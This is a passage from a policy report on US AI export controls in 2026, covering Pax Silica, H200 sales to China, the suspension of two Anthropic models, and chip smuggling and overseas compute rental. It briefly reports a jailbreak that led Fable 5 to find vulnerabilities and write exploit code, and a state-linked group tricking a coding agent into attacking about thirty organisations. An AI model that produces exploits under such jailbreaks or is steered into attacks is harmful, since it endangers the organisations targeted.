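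That left the draft open to criticism from several sides. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agreed that it could help prevent the spread of sensitive technology, but thought the worldwide requirement was too broad and could be used as leverage over allies rather than for security. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent on the day of the report. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's policy of encouraging exports, and on 13 March a government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it.

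Because of the withdrawal, most buyers did not have to invest in exchange for access. The Gulf agreements did not change, so governments that already needed licences still faced terms that the US government had found too controversial to apply to everyone.

### The American AI Exports Program

Three days later the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited American companies to apply to a scheme that Trump had ordered in July 2025. The American AI Exports Program promotes sales of complete AI systems. The idea is to sell a buyer everything from the processor to the finished application, so that it has little need for a Chinese supplier at any level. Leicht lists what the president's order says a full package should contain:

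- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Applications come from consortia led by American industry rather than from foreign governments. Consortia could submit proposals for 90 days from 1 April 2026. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and have a package ready to sell around the world. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one opportunity and supplies only what that customer needs, which gives smaller firms a chance to take part. The commerce secretary chooses among the applicants after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

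The export programme appeals to buyers because it offers a working system from one group of sellers with Washington's approval. A health ministry could ask for a hospital service without first working out which chips, networks and models it needs. The American government can also help with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy, although Leicht doubted that its export finance agencies had enough money or its negotiators enough staff. The programme puts the first burden on American sellers and tries to influence buyers through what they are offered, whereas the withdrawn draft would have made large buyers everywhere seek permission.

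Leicht worries most that many buyers do not know what they need. A government might insist on a prestigious cluster for training models when its economy would gain more from cheap computing power to run existing ones. The government might then blame the American package and turn to China. Leicht also questions why the package must include applications, since a ministry's needs will change, and would let buyers choose their own. This would make the programme more attractive to countries that distrust a ready-made American system, but would tie them less tightly to the United States.

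### Selling the H200 to China

The US government was preparing to allow sales of better chips to China while it was asking other countries to avoid Chinese technology. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and BIS published the terms on 13 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, roughly the same as the H100's and more than three times the level at which BIS began requiring licences for China in 2022.

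Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, set out the main conditions:

- The sale must not seriously delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users.
- The seller must document who will use the chips and prevent resale and unauthorised remote access.
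- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

These conditions do more to protect American supply and revenue than to limit Chinese capability. Some researchers estimated that China could buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make in 2026. That would be about 20 times the number of H100s the diffusion framework would have allowed India or Poland through 2027. Tang and Tran doubt that officials could check how Chinese customers used the chips, since a buyer can redirect them after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

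The Chinese government then restricted imports. According to reports that Tang and Tran cite, it approved them selectively, sometimes made companies buy domestic chips as well, and warned them not to buy foreign chips unless necessary. Beijing seems to have wanted enough H200s to relieve its shortage but not so many that Huawei lost its customers. This weakens the best American argument for the sales, which is that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran conclude that the policy helps China train models in the short term without slowing its effort to replace American technology.

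The sales also weaken Washington's case to its partners for restraint. If the leader of the group itself sells to the target, the other suppliers may conclude that the security benefit of restraint has gone or was never large. In the repeated game, they would then need much more patience to keep refusing sales.

American officials can reply that selling China chips but not lithography machines is consistent, because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete, while a lithography machine helps China make its own chips for many years. That argument would persuade allies more easily if Washington were not collecting a quarter of the chips' value while asking Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up income from China for the sake of security.

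### What the Pax Silica members promised

The State Department launched a broader partnership, Pax Silica, in Washington on 12 December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200 sales. It aims to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce dependence on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) names seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands, the country that makes EUV machines, attended the launch but did not sign. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, later endorsed the principles in a separate statement without becoming a formal signatory, according to the Italian magazine Startmag.

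NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration, in which the signatories "encourage" joint projects, recognise the importance of coordinating enforcement of their rules on sensitive technology, and "seek" to use only networks and data centres free from control by countries of concern. They will also "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The text does not name China. It contains no list of restricted goods, no duty to consult before selling what another member has refused to sell, and no promise of a specific number of chips. Even Wassenaar, the loosest of the older groups, has a common list and requires members to report some sales that undercut another member's refusal. By that standard, Pax Silica is not yet a supplier regime, though its members could build one.

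Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026, adding buyers with money and energy. India, Finland and Sweden were among those that joined later. At a second summit in Washington on 25 June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the partnership, announced that the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign that week. Startmag put the total at 24, while Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22.

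The 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity favoured growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government could sign the statement without fully joining Pax Silica. Estonia signed it and became an observer, as the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) explains.

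### The argument over national technology

Helberg opposes the idea that each country should build its own chips, clouds and models. Startmag reports that he contrasts "digital sovereignty", which could lead to "synchronized mediocrity", with "innovation sovereignty". He thinks Israel and the Emirates show that a small country can build a strong technology sector on American products.

Leicht argues in more detail that a government cannot gain lasting independence by buying a large stock of chips, because it has to replace them after a few years and still needs somebody else's models. Leicht thinks many governments would do better to use American systems and find something valuable to contribute, but accepts that they are partly right to see American operators as a limit on their freedom. Leicht therefore suggests letting governments run open models on the hardware or take control of it after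 a few years. A country that fears losing access to a better system can reasonably pay for a less advanced one. Washington had restricted foreign access to two leading American models less than two weeks before the June summit.

France objected most strongly. *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that French officials described the partnership as an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it conflicted with the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. On 27 March, France held up the European Commission's request for authority to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France and several other governments wanted to know who would run the partnership, how it would relate to the G7, and whether it would affect Europe's own decisions on export controls and foreign investment.

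Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join as a bloc. Several member states were already joining on their own, which would have left Brussels with less influence over the terms. After consulting the State Department, the Commission assured governments that the declaration was not legally binding and would not interfere with EU decisions. According to the journalist Paulic, the Commission also received a commitment that Pax Silica would not replace the G7's work. France then let the process continue, and the Commission signed on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argued that international cooperation would support Europe's technological sovereignty.

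### A cheap commitment

The assurances that satisfied France also show that members give up little. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Fudan scholar Ding Chun, who calls the partnership a geopolitical expression rather than an enforceable arrangement. Ding also warns that Europe could face American pressure to buy more and accept extraterritorial rules. Such pressure is possible, but it would come from American law and trade policy, which applied to Europe before it signed. The EU had already agreed in a trade deal to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

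Signing the Pax Silica declaration evidently does not determine what a supplier will withhold. The Netherlands is the clearest example. It joined in the same month that its ministers argued against the MATCH Act in Washington, and it has continued to resist American demands on servicing ASML's machines in China.

Membership does not determine what buyers will receive either. Saudi Arabia got its chip approval in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) did not list it as a member in June. Qatar joined in January but did not get its chip agreement, which it negotiated separately, until November. Members can also keep buying from China, so a government may join simply because membership requires almost nothing of it and might help in later talks.

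Pax Silica could become more valuable if its projects succeed. At the June summit, Helberg announced several, including a training scheme with Stanford University, an economic security zone in Kazakhstan and a $50 million American contribution to PaxPass, an application meant to speed up shipments of AI goods. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* welcomes the training scheme and a pilot project in Panama but finds few tangible results so far, and warns that the partnership will lose relevance unless members see clear benefits. The PaxPass contribution is also very small compared with the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that Washington has agreed to let companies send to Qatar alone.

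## The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours, and customers could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Until then, American export controls had restricted chips, machines and, briefly, model weights. This was the first time they had stopped people from using a model that was already running.

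### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

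The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms also lost access because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the duty to comply fell on the developer.

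| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for any foreign person | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted some partners for Mythos 5 | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Nobody until the next day | Approved American organisations |
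| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | General public | Approved organisations, with talks about others |

The exemption of 26 June covered "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first to benefit were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 before a British power company could.

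The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, quick warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers got their access back, but these commitments did not entitle them to notice before another cut-off. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

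The interruption was only a mild test of dependence on American models. Fable 5 had been public for just three days, so few organisations can have built much on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, but the order's main effect was to show that Washington could have frontier models withdrawn.

### The report from Amazon

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

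The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

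Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim more easily. If the claim is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Officials may have had another reason for haste. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* summarises a report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That fear would explain better than the Amazon report why the order included a model that the public could not use. But this is a second-hand account of officials' fears, not evidence that anyone gained access.

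### A licence to use a running service

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it immediately needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can send one without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. They have used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

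Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the concern about cyberattacks, but it does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Manchester from the models.

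It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. Most answers would not, so a complete ban makes sense only if the safeguards cannot separate the two.
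- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet.

The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

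If the government's reading is correct, it could also cut foreign customers off from many other cloud services, especially security software that looks for vulnerabilities.

### Speed and published criteria

The security case for acting fast is serious. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report Anthropic's estimate that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A preview of a later model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If the safeguards on such a model fail, an attacker can collect working exploits before officials finish drafting a rule, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the controls but accept that this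 could give a hostile state real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

Critics reply that the government caused the damage by acting without published criteria or consultation. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that supplier states publish their criteria and keep access open for allied cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators, even when they cut off everyone else. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access without warning drives European and Asian customers to other suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of comprehensive federal AI law, which left officials to improvise with export controls.

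These arguments are compatible, since a government can act within an hour under criteria it published a year earlier. The critics are most convincing about exemptions. Washington took two weeks to approve any, although allied cybersecurity agencies were an obvious group to exempt from the start. Nationality was also a poor measure of the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Publishing criteria would have helped allies predict a cut-off, but it would not have solved the underlying problem that they could not prevent one.

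On 2 June, ten days before the letter, a US executive order created a voluntary review in which developers would let the government test a model's cyber capabilities up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, and officials had until 1 August to produce a framework.

On 26 June, in the first large release after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Officials had asked for the limit, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI called it a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. This time, foreign customers had to wait for a new model but did not lose anything they were already using.

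The review is still hard for outsiders to judge. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls it a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A foreign government in December 2026 knows that Washington reviews leading models before release, but has little basis for predicting which ones it will hold back, or from whom.

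### What allied governments said and did

European politicians reacted within days. On 15 June Anne Le Hénanff, France's AI minister, argued that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence (RTL, *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West*, 2026). The same day the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, described the suspension as a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cut-offs (*Dependence Day?*, 2026). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 16 June 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

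The European Commission did not reject controls on dangerous models, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that they should not discriminate against trusted partners: "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, noted that Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica when Washington cut it off along with everyone else. The Commission's complaint about who the order covered supports the critics who blame the way Washington acted.

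G7 leaders were meeting in Evian, France, that week. On 17 June President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. Macron also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government could switch off access. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters that the technology should be "available for all countries", according to The National (2026).

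The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could have been countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Their joint statement was a modest result for governments that had just lost access to two models. It promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

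Governments acted more cautiously than they spoke. The EU's main answer to technological dependence, a package covering chips, cloud computing and AI, came out on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and a tripling of data centre capacity within five to seven. But the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Britain had also acted before the cut-off, launching the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April. Macron promised more money for French AI at a summit press conference, but this is weak evidence that France will spend it.

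The Commission made the clearest decision on 25 June, when it signed the Pax Silica declaration while Europeans were still locked out of both models. The Gulf states also kept buying American hardware. The Emirates accepted new American terms for chips in July, and Qatar reached its own chip agreement in November. These buyers may still have worried about cut-offs. A country that owns its chips can keep using them after a quarrel, so buying American hardware can be partly a precaution against losing American models.

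Some rival developers saw an opportunity. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order, and Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to Washington. Sakana's advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have had its model almost ready before the order, because a competitive model takes much longer than a day to develop.

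### Running a model or training one

"Sovereign AI", the usual name for national control over AI, can mean anything from renting a local data centre to training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over running models from the ability to train them, because the costs are so different. The table uses their estimates, which they call rough.

| Aim | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
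| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Test models and train people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Train one frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Build a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
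| Build a one-gigawatt AI data centre | Almost $40 billion |

A poorer country can wait for training to become cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If cost falls in proportion, a country that can spend 1/k of what a frontier model costs today must wait about 8 × log₂ k months to match that model. With a tenth of the money it waits about 27 months, and with a hundredth about 53. Better chips would shorten the wait. But spending on frontier training runs has grown by a factor of at least 2.4 a year since 2016, and at that rate the leaders would be spending about seven times as much after 27 months.

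Even rich governments are far behind in computing power. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, fewer in total than the 550,000 in a single American facility, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times that.

National projects also rely heavily on foreign companies. The Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS published in April 2026, found that about 70 per cent of the projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Four-fifths of those partners were American. The Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves its dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

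Still, some kinds of dependence are easier to live with than others. A country that owns its chips and has stored the weights of an open model keeps much more when access ends than one that rents a model.

Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council warns African governments that they would not fully protect themselves by requiring American companies to host their models locally, because US jurisdiction generally covers the technology and the company wherever the servers are. African countries could pool money to build their own capacity, but this might take five to ten years.

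Running a large model is also expensive. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and the model's Chinese developer recommends at least 64 accelerators. A ministry can afford one such system, but serving a whole country would take many. Much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model.

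Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different supplier states, and to practise switching to a model they hold themselves. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, a week before the Anthropic letter, similarly told the United States' own security agencies to draw on diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### The Galileo precedent

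Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated cut-offs to drive customers away, and cite satellite navigation as a warning. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate for years. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

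Galileo is the only case that tests whether allies build substitutes when a friendly supplier can cut off their access, because Russia and China had military reasons not to rely on Washington. It supports the claim, since European governments approved the project in 2002, two years after the United States improved the civilian GPS signal, so better service had not settled their doubts about American control. But they also wanted contracts for their space industry and a share of a growing market, and nobody can say whether they would have paid for Galileo for security alone.

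Most American allies never built a global satellite navigation system. Britain began to study one in 2018, when leaving the EU threatened its access to Galileo's secure government signal, but dropped the plan in 2020. Losing a service from a friendly supplier gave Britain a reason to replace it, but not a strong enough one to justify the cost while GPS was still available.

A full substitute is harder to build for AI than for satellite navigation. Galileo took until 2016 to offer its first services, but a position accurate to a few metres was as useful then as it had been in 2002. A country that took 14 years to match the AI models of 2026 would have models that were badly out of date. But Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies control the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

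European phones kept using GPS after Galileo arrived, and having both signals makes losing GPS less dangerous. A country could get similar protection in AI by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own chips while it uses the American service. Many governments could afford this backup, but few could pay for a European or British copy of the American frontier models.

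## How excluded buyers still obtain chips, compute and models

Open-weight models also help the Chinese companies that the US government wants to keep away from the best American hardware, and these companies have four other routes. They buy diverted chips, rent computing power abroad, train their models on the outputs of American models, and use Chinese-made chips. An export licence binds the seller at the time of sale, but these routes mostly begin after the sale or involve something that American law has not traditionally treated as an export.

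### Diverted chips

A diverted chip usually leaves the factory legally. A distributor or cloud company takes delivery in a country that is allowed to buy it and then forwards it to China. Dealers in China can trade such chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid it.

In the largest court case, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and they appear to believe that at least half of the total did. A smaller case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that covered 1,776 H100s. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips do not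 prove smuggling, though American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations of chip smuggling to China and reaches a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This unit measures each chip by the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Most of the allegations were still unproven when the study appeared in April 2026, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators surely missed some smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that they had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips, with 25 per cent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

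The estimated total depends largely on the share of the trade that investigators are assumed to have found. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

Epoch AI also estimated the total from the Chinese side, by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, against 530,000 from the diversion cases. The table compares the combined result with two earlier estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

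| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method of counting dealers. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

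In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as when two countries classify a server differently or disagree about where it was shipped from.

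Much of the trade consists of small deals. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, in purchases hidden inside larger contracts. Inspectors who concentrated on big data centres would miss sales like these.

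Malaysia and Singapore are well placed to stop the larger shipments. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister said the government would tighten its rules, Fortune (2025) reported. Close monitoring would require trained inspectors and slow a trade that brings in a lot of investment. The United States could instead shift more of the work to chipmakers. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The cost would fall first on Nvidia, but foreign governments might also dislike owning chips that an American company can locate.

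### Rented compute abroad

A Chinese company that rents a chip in Indonesia never takes possession of it, so the ban on shipping that chip to China does not apply. In May, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that such rentals were legal even when the data centre was in the United States. Chinese companies mostly rented elsewhere, probably because American agencies can more easily collect intelligence on computers on American soil.

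Some of the deals are large. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion of leases with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese firms, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Customers do not need a fast connection. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised.

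Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute Chinese customers rent. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out their chips, and the capacity that leading American developers use. That left about 9 million for rent, the most that Chinese customers could have. Publicly recorded deals suggest about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably near that. A ChinaTalk simulation gave about 1 million. Some of the reported capacity may not be running yet, and some deals have presumably stayed secret, so the 670,000 estimate could be too high or too low.

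Closing this route would be expensive for the host countries. Tan expects the South-East Asian data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. The United States could lose a way to see what Chinese developers are doing, and China, which makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, could retaliate by withholding them.

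### The licensing rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to restrict remote access. Chinese AI companies expected tighter controls and were already trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

The rule took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its two main licence requirements:

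- **Data centres with Chinese customers.** A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
- **Five countries.** A seller also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports.

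"Significant" means a total processing score of more than 12 million, which is about 758 H100s or roughly 200 newer GB300s. Tencent's planned lease of 6,000 GB300s from Nscale in Indonesia is about 30 times that threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion framework would have controlled a model. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent.

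BIS anticipated some obvious evasions. It adds up the compute of data centres that operate as one, and it requires a licence if a centre switches to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. A company could still divide its work among unconnected centres, but it would need more than 130 of them, each below the limit, to match the compute of 100,000 H100s, and training one model across so many sites would be very awkward. Hiding the customer's identity looks easier. Tan notes that shell companies can conceal an owner and that private networks can hide a user's location.

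Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier deals were legal are open to challenge.

The rule still depends on controlling hardware. Tan notes that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, so the rule probably leaves Chinese customers free to rent from data centres there. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. IAPS's policy brief on the bill, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

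Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports another gap, which is that BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a very large and genuine need for these systems, and somebody would have to check that it did not train other models on the same chips.

Enforcement would fall largely on cloud companies. Tan cites American government audits that found BIS struggling to enforce even its hardware controls. BIS now also has to run a system that others designed. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked was unusual.

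The choice of countries also raises doubts. BIS says that all five have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the agency gave no country-specific evidence. C4ADS traced shipments through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, so the public record offers no obvious case for singling out Brazil. The exemption for American companies is harder still to defend to the host governments. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import if it reports them, although both need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

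Singapore responded cautiously, saying it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia was similarly cautious about the hard-drive story in 2025, promising to verify the reports. Neither response is a commitment to enforce American rules. Washington has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, which gives them a reason to cooperate but does little to persuade them that the system is fair.

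The rule has already affected honest customers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. The suspension will hurt the region's data centre industry well before anyone can tell whether the rule has reduced the number of Chinese models.

### Distillation

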